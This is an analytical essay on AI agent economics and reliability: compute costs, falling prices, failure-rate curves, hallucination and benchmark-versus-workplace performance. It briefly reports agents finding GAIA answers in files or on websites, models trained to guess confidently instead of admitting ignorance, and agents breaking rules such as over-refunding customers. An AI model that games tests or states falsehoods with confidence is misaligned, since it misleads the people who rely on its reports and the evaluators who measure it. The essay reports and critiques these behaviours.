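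Developers reduce the cost of using models by training small models on the reasoning of large ones, teaching models to reason more concisely, and computing each token with less work. Better chips also help. If costs fall by a factor of 5 to 10 each year, a model that costs 30 times as much to use because it reasons for longer would be back to the old price in about one and a half to two years.

Denain also doubts the RL estimate. The estimate relies on slopes that Ord read from a few points on charts without numbers, and those slopes can change with the training method. In one experiment, a newer RL method improved scores more than twice as steeply as an older one. If OpenAI could double the slope in the o1 chart, adding RL compute would improve scores as much as adding inference compute, and Ord's 10,000x estimate would shrink to 100x. But the experiment used much less compute than o1 or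 o3 did, so nobody knows whether its result holds for the largest models.

Denain is more convincing about RL than about inference costs. On RL, Ord's forecast of a sharp drop in returns depends on the 10,000x figure, which is hard to give much weight. On inference, they mostly discuss different costs. Denain shows that a capability gets cheaper after a model first reaches it, while Ord worries about the cost of reaching the next one. Both can be right, and a company that always wants the best model will keep paying the high initial price.

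### Longer reasoning or larger tasks

Rising compute use isn't always a bad sign. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that models now do larger tasks, which take more compute. It argues that most recent progress probably hasn't come from an unsustainable rise in inference compute.

Suppose an agent does a one-hour task for $10, and a skilled person would charge $100. Two years later, an agent does a 12-hour task for $120, and a person would charge $1,200. The cost of a task has risen twelvefold, but the agent still costs a tenth as much as the person. If the agent had cost $1,100 for the longer task, it would have lost most of its price advantage, and the next increase in task length might not be worth paying for.

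The best way to tell these cases apart is to cap an agent's spending on each task at a fixed share of what a person would charge, say 10%. If time horizons grow as fast under the cap as without it, larger tasks explain the rising costs. If they grow much more slowly, part of the trend comes from using more and more computation for each hour of human work.

Gundlach and colleagues compared how fast test scores rose overall with how fast they rose at a fixed cost. On the science questions of GPQA Diamond, scores rose only about half as fast at a fixed cost as they did overall. The test's questions were the same in 2024 and 2025, so larger tasks can't explain the extra spending, which must have gone into larger models or longer reasoning.

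Rising costs explained much less of the progress on AIME problems and SWE-bench Verified. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning helped more on mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of using a model. Ord would expect roughly the opposite. Their data end in November 2025 and include only 19 models for SWE-bench Verified.

### How fast old capabilities get cheaper

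Luke Emberson and David Roodman of Epoch AI made the broadest estimate of how fast prices are falling in *The Plunging Price of Thought* (2026). As Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias* describes it, they took five benchmarks in mathematics, science and puzzle games and found the cheapest model that could reach each score at each date. Their costs reflect both the price per token and the number of tokens each model used. Since 2023, the cost of reaching a given score has fallen by about 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year (1/0.53⁴ ≈ 13). By comparison, the price of DNA sequencing fell 1.84-fold a year and the price of lithium-ion batteries 1.16-fold.

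In their most striking example, OpenAI's o3 answered GPQA Diamond questions for about $0.30 each in early 2025. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna did equally well for $0.0004 each, a 725-fold drop in price. That is about 80-fold a year, six times the average rate.

Other studies give a wide range:

| Study | What it measures | Fall in price a year |
|---|---|---|
| Emberson and Roodman | Cheapest model at each score, five benchmarks | 13x |
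| Gundlach and colleagues | Cost of running three benchmarks, at a given score | 5x–10x |
| *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) | Cost per correct answer, MATH-500 | 24x |
| *Cost-of-Pass* | Cost per correct answer, AIME 2024 | 3x |
| Earlier Epoch AI estimate | Price per token at a given score, six benchmarks | 9x–900x |

The highest figures come from prices per token. Those overstate the savings, because newer models may charge less for each token but use many more of them. Gundlach and colleagues avoid this by multiplying the number of tokens each model used by their price, and then fitting

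log(price) = β₀ + β₁ × (score) + β₂ × (date),

where they first convert the score to log-odds so that it has no upper limit. β₂ shows how fast the price falls once the fit allows for differences in score. They got 5x to 10x a year for models that offered the best score for their price, and nearly half that for all models.

*Cost-of-Pass* divides the cost of an attempt by the chance that it succeeds. If an attempt costs 10 cents and works a quarter of the time, a correct answer costs 40 cents on average. The part of this cost above an estimated floor halved every 2.6 months on MATH-500, a set of competition problems, and every 7.1 months on AIME. The total cost fell more slowly. On knowledge questions and simple arithmetic, the cost fell sharply after the first few models and then levelled off.

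The most sobering result comes from *Razavi-Bench*, where the median correct answer cost $0.052 from older models and $0.039 from those released since July 2026, a fall of only a quarter. The median fell because cheaper models had learned to answer the questions. On any single question, the typical correct answer cost more than before because models wrote more. The cost of reaching a given total score still fell sharply, but a company gets these large savings only if it keeps looking for the cheapest model that is good enough. Pplware reports that Emberson and Roodman don't think most users do this.

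### Why the price falls

Part of the fall in prices comes from better technology and part from competition. To separate the two, Gundlach and colleagues looked at open-weight models. Any company can run these, so competition keeps their prices close to the cost of computing. After removing the effect of cheaper hardware, the researchers found that prices still fell about 3x a year, which they attribute to better algorithms, including better data and distillation.

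Including cheaper chips, technology alone cuts prices about 4.5-fold a year. That is still very fast, but well below 13-fold. The rest of the 13-fold decline may not last, because competition can remove a company's profit from a price only once.

OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80% in one day and credited more efficient software in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026). According to Tom's Hardware's *AI companies are now racing to the bottom*, Luna could then match GPT-5.4, the flagship of four months earlier, at about one-thirteenth of the price per token. Before the cut, Luna cost about two-fifths of GPT-5.4's price. OpenAI's costs may have fallen that much, or it may have accepted a smaller profit to keep customers, and it's impossible to tell which from prices alone.

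The cost of a capability falls fastest when models first reach it. On average across the five benchmarks, Emberson and Roodman found that the cost of a given score fell 66% a quarter (75-fold a year) when a model first reached it, and 32% a quarter (4.7-fold a year) two years later. Emberson and Roodman suggest, but did not test, that the first company to reach a new level can charge extra until its rivals catch up. The slower rate is close to the 4.5-fold a year from technology alone, which may be a coincidence but is what one would expect if competition lowered prices mostly in the early period.

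The price of an AI capability falls more slowly as the capability gets older, and this would happen even if each new capability got cheaper as fast as the last one had. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* suggests that this slowdown could mean AI progress is slowing, but that doesn't follow. Finding a slowdown in progress would require comparing how fast prices fell for capabilities of the same age in different years.

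A better objection in the same article is that developers may train models for well-known tests. Prices fell faster on benchmarks without random elements, which are easier to prepare for. The price of useful work is therefore probably falling more slowly than 13-fold a year, though nobody knows by how much.

### Cheaper and dearer at the same time

The best models are getting more expensive to use, even though old capabilities are getting cheaper. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running frontier models on their benchmarks rose 3x to 18x a year.

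Suppose the initial cost of each year's new frontier task is five times that of the previous year's, and the cost of any task then falls tenfold a year.

| Task first possible in | 2026 price | 2027 price | 2028 price |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $10 | $1 | $0.10 |
| 2027 | | $50 | $5 |
| 2028 | | | $250 |

With the same models at the same prices, costs fall 100-fold in two years for a company that keeps doing the 2026 task, while a company that always moves to the newest task pays 25 times as much.

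Uber seems to have been in the second position. IMD, a business school, reports that the company used up its 2026 AI budget in four months after 5,000 engineers adopted a coding agent that cost $500 to $2,000 per engineer per month. That is $2.5 million to $10 million a month in total. Older tools would have cost much less, but presumably the engineers found the new one worth using.

A chip shortage would widen the gap between the best models and the ones most people use. Epoch AI expects that it would raise the price of the best models and that most people would move to smaller ones. Those people might hardly notice, since the smaller models would soon be as good as the best ones had been.

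This makes it quite likely that today's best capabilities will be cheap by 2030. Even if costs fall by only 4.5x a year, a task that costs $1,000 in late 2026 would cost about $2.40 four years later. Frontier progress is less certain because it depends on what people will pay for results that no cheaper model can deliver. They could pay millions of dollars for the solution to a hard scientific problem, but they won't pay much more than a person's wage for a routine office task.

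The savings also have limits. Denain thinks that models below some size may never make good general agents, however carefully developers train them, and that heavily distilled models tend to fail more often on unfamiliar tasks. So a small model that matches a large one on a benchmark may not be able to replace it.

### Signs that returns are falling

The clearest sign that Ord's concern is justified would be a widening gap between the best models and the best affordable ones. Epoch AI could track this gap by publishing a version of its capabilities index that includes only results below a fixed cost per task. The full index now rises 14 points a year. If it kept that pace while the capped version slowed to a few points a year, developers would be relying on customers to pay more and more for each improvement. If both rose at about the same pace, Ord's concern would be much weaker.

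Slower price declines could also be a sign that developers are running out of ways to make new abilities efficient. For example, capabilities that models first reached in 2025 might become 50 times cheaper within a year, while those first reached in 2027 become only five times cheaper. A single year wouldn't be enough evidence, since a chip shortage could raise prices temporarily.

To show whether returns to reinforcement learning (RL) are falling, a developer would have to publish a model's scores at several levels of RL compute, with the length of the answers held fixed. The chart would also need numbers on its compute axis, which OpenAI left off its charts in 2024. If returns were falling, each tenfold increase in compute would raise the score by less than the one before. The test would need problems that models still often fail, because a model that already scores 97% can gain only three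 more points.

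## Whether reliability rises with capability

Better models make fewer mistakes on tasks that older models could already do. But an agent can work unsupervised on important tasks only if its mistakes are very rare, and it is hard to predict when that will happen. METR's published time horizons stop at 80% success, so any forecast for 99% has to extrapolate beyond what anyone has measured.

### Extending the curve to 99%

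The simplest shape comes from Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* He assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, counted in human working time. Its success rate then decays like a radioactive isotope. If *T* is the 50% time horizon, the success rate on a task of length *t* is

0.5^(*t*/*T*).

An agent that completes half of all one-day tasks completes only a quarter of two-day tasks, because it has to succeed on both days. This would make sense if long tasks were chains of smaller ones and agents rarely recovered from a mistake.

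Suppose *T* is 16 hours. The agent succeeds 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes, and 99.9% of the time on tasks of about 1.4 minutes. To do 16-hour tasks with 99% success, it needs a 50% horizon 69 times as long, which takes 6.1 doublings. Reaching 99.9% success takes 9.4 doublings.

METR fits a logistic curve instead:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*T*)^β)

Here β describes how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. METR estimated that an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about 3 hours. A curve through those two points has a β of about 0.83.

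Hamilton (2026) tried a third shape, the Weibull curve, which engineers use to study how machines wear out:

0.5^((*t*/*T*)^κ)

If κ is 1, this is Ord's curve. If κ is below 1, the chance of failing in the next minute falls as the task goes on. The same two points give a κ of about 0.68.

The table shows what each curve implies for an agent with a 16-hour horizon.

| Curve | Success rate | Longest task at that rate now | Doublings until it can do 16-hour tasks | Years at 4 months each | Years at 7 months each |
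|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant risk | 99% | 14 minutes | 6.1 | 2.0 | 3.6 |
| Logistic | 99% | 4 minutes | 8.0 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| Weibull | 99% | 2 minutes | 9.0 | 3.0 | 5.3 |
| Constant risk | 99.9% | 1.4 minutes | 9.4 | 3.1 | 5.5 |
| Logistic | 99.9% | 14 seconds | 12.0 | 4.0 | 7.0 |
| Weibull | 99.9% | 4 seconds | 13.9 | 4.6 | 8.1 |

If horizons double every four months from spring 2026, agents would reach 99% success on 16-hour tasks in 2028 or 2029, whichever curve is right. At the older pace of one doubling every seven months, they would reach it between late 2029 and mid-2031. Across both paces, they would reach 99.9% between 2029 and 2034. Ordinary progress could therefore produce very reliable agents within five years, but only if horizons keep doubling quickly and the curve keeps its shape.

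There is some evidence that reliability rises with capability. In METR's original data, the 50% horizon doubled every 212 days and the 80% horizon every 213. Ord later noticed in Hamilton's results that the shape parameter, κ, had changed little as models improved. If κ stays fixed, horizons at every success rate grow at the same speed.

Claude Opus 4.5 had an excellent 50% horizon but only an average 80% horizon, which suggests a flatter curve, yet Hamilton's estimate of its κ was similar to those for other models. Ord says he doesn't know why and suspects there is too little data on any single model to tell.

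### Why the data cannot settle the shape

Hamilton compared the logistic and Weibull curves on 14 models, and each fitted better for seven. The curves nearly coincide between 20% and 80% success and separate only at the extremes.

Ord has since given up the constant-risk curve. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he slightly prefers the Weibull curve and reports that its 99% horizon is one-twentieth of the logistic curve's. (The gap in the table is only twofold because both curves there have to pass through the same two points.) He concludes that horizons at 99% are "deeply uncertain", which seems right. Hamilton estimates that telling the curves apart would take more than 10,000 to 20,000 tasks if agents failed about once in 10,000 attempts.

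The 80% horizons are uncertain too. METR (2026) notes that errors in its estimates of how long tasks take people probably make 80% horizons look too short and the best models' 50% horizons look too long. By one method, the 50% horizons of frontier models should be cut by about 30%, though METR can't rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. A 30% cut would give Mythos Preview a 50% horizon of about 11 hours. Under the constant-risk curve, its 80% horizon would then be 3.6 hours, which is not far from METR's estimate, so Ord may have given up his first curve too soon.

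Another problem, raised by Moss (2026) in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, is that tasks can take people equally long but differ greatly in how hard they are for a model. The 80% horizon can change by a factor of ten depending on whether it describes a typical task of a given length or an average over easy and hard ones.

This variation could also produce the falling risk that Hamilton found. Suppose an agent has a half-life of one hour on half of all tasks and 16 hours on the other half. Its risk of failure stays constant within each task. Across all tasks, though, it appears to have a 27% chance of failing in the first hour and only a 4% chance of failing in the sixteenth, because almost all the attempts that get that far are on the tasks with the longer half-life.

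Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that no logistic or Weibull curve of success against task length can rule out a risk of failure that rises during a task. He then uses METR's repeated runs, which contain more information than these curves. If two runs of the same task tend to succeed or fail together, much of the failure must come from differences between tasks. He finds no evidence that the risk falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results suggest that it rises. In the newer data, the answer depends on whether METR timed people on the tasks or estimated the times. All of these results depend on assumptions that he can't test with the data.

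For a company, why agents fail matters more than the exact shape of the failure curve. If agents fail more as a job goes on because they build on their own mistakes, the company can split long jobs into short ones and check each part. If some tasks are too hard for the agents, splitting them won't help much, and the company has to learn which tasks not to assign.

### How small gains add up

The earlier example of a 50-step task showed that small gains per step add up. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, give a general formula for this. If an agent gets each step right with probability *p* and never repairs a mistake, the number of steps it can complete with success rate *s* is

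*H* = ln(*s*) / ln(*p*).

An agent that gets 99% of steps right can do about 69 steps before its chance of a perfect run falls to one half. At 99.9% per step, it can do 693. On a test of single steps, that improvement raises the score by less than one percentage point, which looks like stagnation. High reliability is still hard, because even at 99.9% per step, the agent can do only about ten steps if it needs a 99% chance of finishing without a mistake.

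Sinha and colleagues gave models a repetitive task that needs no planning. Each model received a dictionary that assigned numbers to many common words. At every turn it received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first turn right, but even the best in the first experiment, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being correct after 15 turns. Larger models stayed correct for much longer than smaller ones, although the task required no extra knowledge.

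The models also became less accurate over successive turns. Sinha and colleagues edited the record of a model's earlier answers to vary the number of mistakes, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more mistakes the record contained, the more the model made. They call this self-conditioning, and it affected even very large models. It did not affect models that reasoned before answering, at least in the Qwen3 family. Deleting the earlier turns also helped.

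In a harder version, models had to add up many numbers in a single turn. Without reasoning, even very large models managed no more than about six steps at 80% accuracy. GPT-5, which did reason, managed 2,176 steps, and Claude 4 Sonnet managed 432. If GPT-5's mistakes were independent, it made roughly one every 10,000 steps.

This is good evidence that more compute, whether in a larger model or in longer reasoning, can make a model much more dependable at following a plan. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* similarly attributes the growth of time horizons on METR's tasks mainly to greater reliability and being better at adapting to mistakes. In real work, however, an agent can follow a wrong plan perfectly. It may also be able to go back and fix a bad step in a good plan, which the formula doesn't allow for.

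### The Princeton reliability tests

Time horizons measure how often agents succeed. Rabanser and colleagues measured how agents behave when someone repeats a task, rewords it or breaks one of the tools. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks, GAIA and τ-bench. GAIA has 165 questions that require browsing the web, reading files and running code. τ-bench simulates an airline's customer service desk. Almost half of its 50 original tasks contained errors, so the researchers used only the 26 that others had verified.

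They ran each task five times and scored the agents on twelve metrics in four groups.

| Group | What the metrics measure |
|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, use the same kinds of action, take them in the same order, and cost about the same |
| Robustness | How much accuracy survives when tools fail, data formats change, or the instructions are reworded |
| Predictability | Whether stated confidence matches the success rate, whether it separates successes from failures, and a combined score for both |
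| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how much harm the violation could do |

The overall score averages the first three groups. It leaves out safety because an average could hide disastrous behavior by an agent that behaves well 99% of the time.

The study measures whether outcomes repeat with the formula given earlier, (2*p* − 1)², which gives 0.64 to an agent that has a probability *p* = 0.9 of succeeding on each task. An early version of the study used an incorrect formula that gave zero to any task on which the five runs did not all have the same outcome. A task with four successes and one failure scored 0, but the corrected formula gives it 0.36.

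The error made agents look less consistent than they were. For the agent with *p* = 0.9, all five runs agree on about 59% of tasks, so the old formula would give it 0.59 on average. The corrected formula gives about 0.71, a little above 0.64 because five runs are too few to show every inconsistency. In the first version of the study, scores for repeating outcomes ranged from 30% to 75%. On Princeton University's tracker, which uses the corrected formula and a slightly newer set of models, they range from 55% to 87%.

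Even after the correction, agents often fail at tasks they have completed before. They tend to take the same kinds of action each time but in a different order. Larger models are sometimes less consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can approach a problem in more ways.

Most agents cope well when a tool fails or a database returns its columns in a new order, scoring close to the maximum. They do worse when someone rewords the instructions, especially on GAIA, where a slightly different reading of the question can lead an agent to run a different web search. Most people would find the broken tool harder to handle than the reworded instructions.

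Recent models break fewer rules, but the most common violation on τ-bench is still getting an amount of money wrong, such as refunding more than the customer paid.

The newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors. Their reliability improved slightly on τ-bench but not on GAIA. The GAIA result suggests that more capable models don't automatically become more reliable.

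GAIA may be a poor test, though. While preparing the final version, the researchers discovered that agents could sometimes find the correct answers in a file or on a website, and blocked access to them. They also ran each benchmark with only one set of tools and instructions per model, and other setups might give different results.

### How closely reliability follows accuracy

Accuracy and reliability appear more closely linked in the tracker's figures than its text suggests. Their correlation across the 15 agents is about 0.92, where 1 would mean that all the points fall on a rising straight line. Comparing the five most accurate agents with the five least accurate shows where the link comes from.

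| Average score | Five least accurate agents | Five most accurate agents |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 33% | 77% |
| Overall reliability | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Consistency | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Robustness | 0.90 | 0.95 |
| Predictability | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Safety (not in the overall score) | 0.90 | 0.98 |

About 70% of the difference in overall reliability comes from predictability, and much of that could come simply from agents being right more often. An agent that reported 90% confidence on every task would have a combined predictability score of 0.45 at 33% accuracy. At 77% accuracy, it would score 0.81, the same as the real agents' average, even though its confidence would not indicate which answers were wrong.

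Calibration has improved in newer Claude models. Their stated confidence tracks their success rates fairly well on GAIA, and Claude Opus 4.7 is slightly underconfident there. But a company that wants to check only the doubtful cases needs to know which answers are likely to be wrong. The metric for this is the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen failure, so guessing scores 0.5. The five most accurate agents average 0.67, only slightly above the 0.60 of the five least accurate, although they are more than twice as accurate.

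The correlation therefore only partly supports the optimists' claim. More accurate agents are more dependable overall, but they are only somewhat better at repeating their successes and identifying their failures. Those are the two abilities a company most needs from agents before it can stop checking their work.

### False statements

Language models sometimes produce confidently worded falsehoods, such as a court case that never happened or a wrong date of birth. Researchers call these *hallucinations*. They differ from an agent's other failures because the model could have avoided them by answering "I don't know."

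Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that hallucinations start as ordinary classification errors. During pre-training, a model learns to produce plausible text. If nothing in the data lets it distinguish a true statement from a false one, it will sometimes produce the false one. For instance, if a person's birthday appears only once in the training data, the model has no pattern to reconstruct it from.

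Post-training could teach a model to say that it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that the usual way of scoring models rewards guessing instead. Suppose a model knows 70 of the answers on a 100-question test and has a one-in-five chance of guessing each of the others. It scores 76 on average if it guesses and 70 if it admits ignorance. Most leaderboards would therefore rank it higher for guessing, even though it would make 24 false statements on average instead of none.

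*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) reaches the same conclusion about current benchmarks. Of the benchmarks it discusses, only WildBench gives partial credit for expressing uncertainty, and even WildBench's scoring guide seems to rate "I don't know" below a fair answer with minor falsehoods.

Greater capability helps with part of this problem. If the model knows 90 of the 100 answers, guessing the other ten produces only eight false statements, a third as many as before. But it still has an incentive to guess, because guessing raises its score from 90 to 92. Kalai and colleagues want the main benchmarks to change how they score answers. If benchmarks deducted one point for each false answer, the first model would score 52 by guessing and 70 by admitting ignorance. The change would be easy to implement, and developers who compete for places on leaderboards would have a reason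 to discourage guessing.

Better scoring would work only if models can detect when they are guessing. Rabanser and colleagues (2026) report discouraging results, although they studied whole tasks and not single facts. They checked whether accuracy rises when an agent skips the tasks it is least confident about. On GAIA it usually did, at least modestly. On τ-bench, most models gained no more than they would have by skipping tasks at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did somewhat better. But the study measured confidence only by asking each agent after it had finished. Training with penalties for false answers might produce much better estimates, and this seems more promising than waiting for larger models to learn every fact.

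### Running the agent several times

As compute gets cheaper, a company can afford to run an agent several times on each task and take the most common answer. As with the two refund agents, this helps only if the runs fail on different tasks.

Suppose two agents both have 90% accuracy. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task. The second always succeeds on the same 80% of tasks, always fails on another 6%, and succeeds about five times in seven on the remaining 14%.

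| Runs per task | Accuracy of the first agent | Accuracy of the second agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 91.2% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 92.0% |
| 9 | 99.9% | 92.8% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 94% |

Running the first agent nine times adds two nines to its reliability. The second agent gains less than three percentage points from the same ninefold increase in compute. No amount of compute would get it past 94%, because it makes the same mistake every time on some tasks.

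Real agents seem closer to the second case. Zhao cites an analysis by Nguyen and Fithian, who found that repeated runs on METR's tasks all had the same outcome 83% of the time. If the runs had been independent, the figure would have been about 60%. He also cites Merlet Echavarría, who measured the task length at which an agent has a 50% chance of succeeding four times in a row. That length was on average about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the ordinary 50% horizon. With independent runs and Ord's constant risk, it would have been four times shorter.

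This agreement between runs means that an agent that has succeeded at a task will probably succeed again, but it also limits how much repetition can improve reliability. In preliminary tests on the adding task, Sinha and colleagues found that majority voting let models complete only slightly longer tasks. The same compute helped far more when used for longer reasoning.

Voting also requires answers that software can compare. Nine copies of an agent might write nine different programs, all correct, so there would be no majority.

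### Checking the answer

A company can also pay for a second model to look for mistakes. Suppose an agent makes a mistake on 100 of 1,000 tasks, and a reviewer catches 90% of the mistakes without rejecting any correct work. If the agent fixes what the reviewer finds, ten mistakes remain. A second, equally accurate reviewer that misses mistakes independently of the first would leave one, for a success rate of 99.9%.

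Now suppose that every reviewer misses the same 25 mistakes because all the models learned from similar data. The first reviewer leaves about 32 mistakes and the second about 26. Further reviewers can't reduce the number below 25, so success can't exceed 97.5%, however cheap compute becomes.

Asking an agent to review its own work has a similar weakness. Sinha and colleagues prompted models to verify their answers at each turn, which only partly prevented earlier mistakes from causing later ones.

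Agents could reduce the work of checking by marking their own doubtful answers. In the earlier example, an agent marked 200 of 10,000 cases as doubtful, including 90 of its 100 mistakes. That would require a score of about 0.94 on the metric for separating successes from failures. The best agent on the Princeton tracker scores 0.75, so current agents fall well short of the example when they report their own confidence.

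The checks that work best bring in information the agent didn't have. Running a program reveals errors that rereading the code might never catch, and comparing a refund with the original payment catches a wrong amount even if every model would have approved it. Cheap compute makes such checks more common, but someone has to build them for each kind of work. So the same model could remain unreliable in a messy office job long after it has become reliable at programming.

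### Counting failures on short tasks

The most useful experiment would measure failures on tasks that agents almost always complete. For an agent with a 16-hour horizon, the constant-risk curve predicts about 4 failures in 1,000 varied five-minute tasks, the logistic curve about 13 and the Weibull curve about 20. A few thousand of these short tasks would be enough to tell the curves apart, so the experiment wouldn't need 16-hour tasks.

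The tasks would have to be new, different from one another, and almost free of faults. Ten broken tasks in 1,000 would be enough to invalidate the result. Running 100 tasks ten times each would be easier, but it would reveal much less than running 1,000 different tasks, because an agent tends to succeed or fail at the same tasks each time.

Repeating the test with each new generation of models would show whether reliability keeps up with capability. If the curve keeps its shape, each doubling of the 50% horizon should cut failures on five-minute tasks by 37% to 50%, depending on which curve is used. Three doublings, which would take about a year at the recent pace, should cut failures to between a quarter and an eighth of their current level. If failures fell by only a third in that time, the forecasts of 99% success by 2028 or 2029 would be far too optimistic, however long the 50% horizon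 had become.

Zhao proposes a further experiment to find the cause of the failures. Researchers would take a long task, cut it off at several lengths, and run each version many times. They could also plant a mistake partway through and see whether the agent notices it. If agents recovered from planted mistakes but kept failing at the same tasks, extra care wouldn't help much, and developers would need to teach the missing skills. If a planted mistake led to many other mistakes, giving today's models shorter assignments and checking each one could make them considerably more reliable.

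## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Most of the evidence for rapid progress comes from tests that a program can score, while real jobs involve vague requests and facts that only a colleague knows. In autumn 2026, OpenAI and Google published figures on how often agents complete tasks that the companies' own staff give them. The agents do much worse on these tasks than their benchmark results suggest. It is less clear whether they are also improving more slowly on these tasks, but that question matters more for the next five years.

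### OpenAI's record of its own research tasks

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) reports that success rates generally rose between January and July on tasks that its research staff gave to coding agents. An AI classifier looked for evidence of how each task had turned out. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed and left out those with an uncertain outcome. In more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks, a person had stepped in at least once.

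OpenAI's November update of *Research acceleration* gives success rates for agents working on their own. For comparison, the last column of the table gives estimated success rates for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on METR's tasks in the spring. These estimates use the logistic curve through the model's 50% and 80% horizons and take three and six hours as typical task lengths.

| Human time needed | OpenAI's tasks, March | OpenAI's tasks, October | METR's tasks, Mythos Preview |
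|---|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% | 80% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% | 69% |

OpenAI's agents roughly doubled their success rate in seven months, but in October that rate was still well below what METR's benchmark would predict for a model from the spring.

Success also depends heavily on the kind of work. Agents succeeded at 79% of tasks involving monitoring a training run, but only 35% of those involving launching one and 25% of those involving writing code for the systems that serve models to users. *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian report on the update, also gives success rates of 72% for answering technical questions and 29% for building the environments used to train and test models.

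The classifier's judgements could be wrong in either direction. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct, so some recorded successes may be failures. Leaving out uncertain outcomes could also distort the success rate. If 30 of 100 tasks succeed, 35 fail and 35 are unclear, the reported rate is 46% (30 of 65), but the true rate could be anywhere from 30% to 65%.

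### Naam's comparison with the benchmarks

In *The Real World vs the Graphs*, Naam converted the company figures into time horizons. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and about nine minutes at Google. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools.

He compared these with horizons estimated from the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among the models METR had tested, the 80% horizon doubled with each gain of about five points on the index. By that rule, the benchmark-based horizon is about nine hours at OpenAI, 33 times as long as the real one, and about six hours at Google, 41 times as long. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimated the length of real tasks by a factor of more than 100.

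Naam took the Google figure from a chart released with Gemini 4 Argon, which Kavukcuoglu (2026) presented in *Gemini 4 Argon* as a model built for real-world coding and office work. The chart covers a single period, so it can't show a trend. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and development, although agents are automating some parts of it with people still involved.

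The nine-hour figure for OpenAI is an extrapolation, but a fair one. Mythos Preview's 80% horizon was about three hours in the spring and would have grown to about nine hours by October if it doubled every four months. With the measured three hours instead of nine, the gap at OpenAI would be about elevenfold.

Naam also says that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than the benchmark trend predicts, and concludes that the gap is widening. This is the more important of his two claims, because steady exponential growth would soon make up for even a 33-fold gap.

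### Fast growth at 50% and slow growth at 80%

The percentages in OpenAI's update allow a rough check. Treating the two groups as three-hour and six-hour tasks, one can draw METR's logistic curve through both points for each month and read off the horizons.

| Success rate | Horizon in March | Horizon in October | Growth | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 54 minutes | 2 hours 21 minutes | 2.6x | 5 months |
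| 80% | 13 minutes | 17 minutes | 1.3x | 19 months |

The 80% horizon for October comes out close to Naam's 16 minutes and has barely grown, but the 50% horizon has been growing almost as fast as horizons on benchmarks. OpenAI says its models have gained 16.4 points a year on its internal version of the capabilities index since August 2025. By the five-point rule, horizons should have grown 3.8x over seven months at that rate. They grew 2.6x at 50% success and 1.3x at 80%.

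The two horizons grew at different speeds because the curve became flatter. Agents got much better at long tasks that they used to fail, while their estimated success on short tasks rose little. If that is right, it weakens the forecasts of 99% success by 2028 or 2029, which assume that the curve keeps its shape.

The result at 80% is fragile, though, because neither group has a success rate near 80%. If agents had succeeded at 32% of the longer tasks in October instead of 35%, the curve would have been steeper and the 80% horizon would have been 30 minutes, more than double the March figure. At 38%, the horizon would have been seven minutes, about half the March figure. The classifier or the choice of tasks could easily shift the success rate by three percentage points either way. The growth at 50% is more reliable because the October success rates are closer to 50%.

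### How much of the gap is real

Some of the 33-fold gap probably comes from how human task times were measured. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* timed people who knew the field but were new to the particular task. A researcher changing code she wrote last month can be much faster. Naam mentions an estimate that the difference could be up to tenfold. In that case, 16 minutes of her time would correspond to 2 hours 40 minutes on METR's scale, and the gap would shrink to about threefold.

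This correction may be too large. OpenAI describes its estimates as the time "a human" would take, which could mean the researcher who made the request or a competent newcomer. If the classifier estimated a newcomer's time, most of the gap would remain. OpenAI could check by asking researchers to time themselves on a few hundred of the tasks.

Bad requests also lower an 80% horizon more than a 50% one. If one request in ten is impossible as written, an agent must complete 89% of the possible ones to succeed at 80% overall. If one in five is impossible, it must complete all the others. METR tries to remove faulty tasks from its benchmark, but a company's staff make such requests every day. Naam's adjustment is meant to account for this, and he says the uncertainty doesn't change his conclusions much. It would help to know how often a human colleague completes the same requests without asking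 a question.

The mix of tasks is a bigger problem for the trend, because staff hand over harder work as agents improve, which could hide progress. Suppose agents go from 80% to 90% success on easy tasks and from 40% to 50% on hard ones, while the share of hard tasks rises from a quarter to three-quarters. Overall success falls from 70% to 60%, even though the agents improved on both kinds of task. Grouping tasks by length helps only if tasks of equal length are equally hard.

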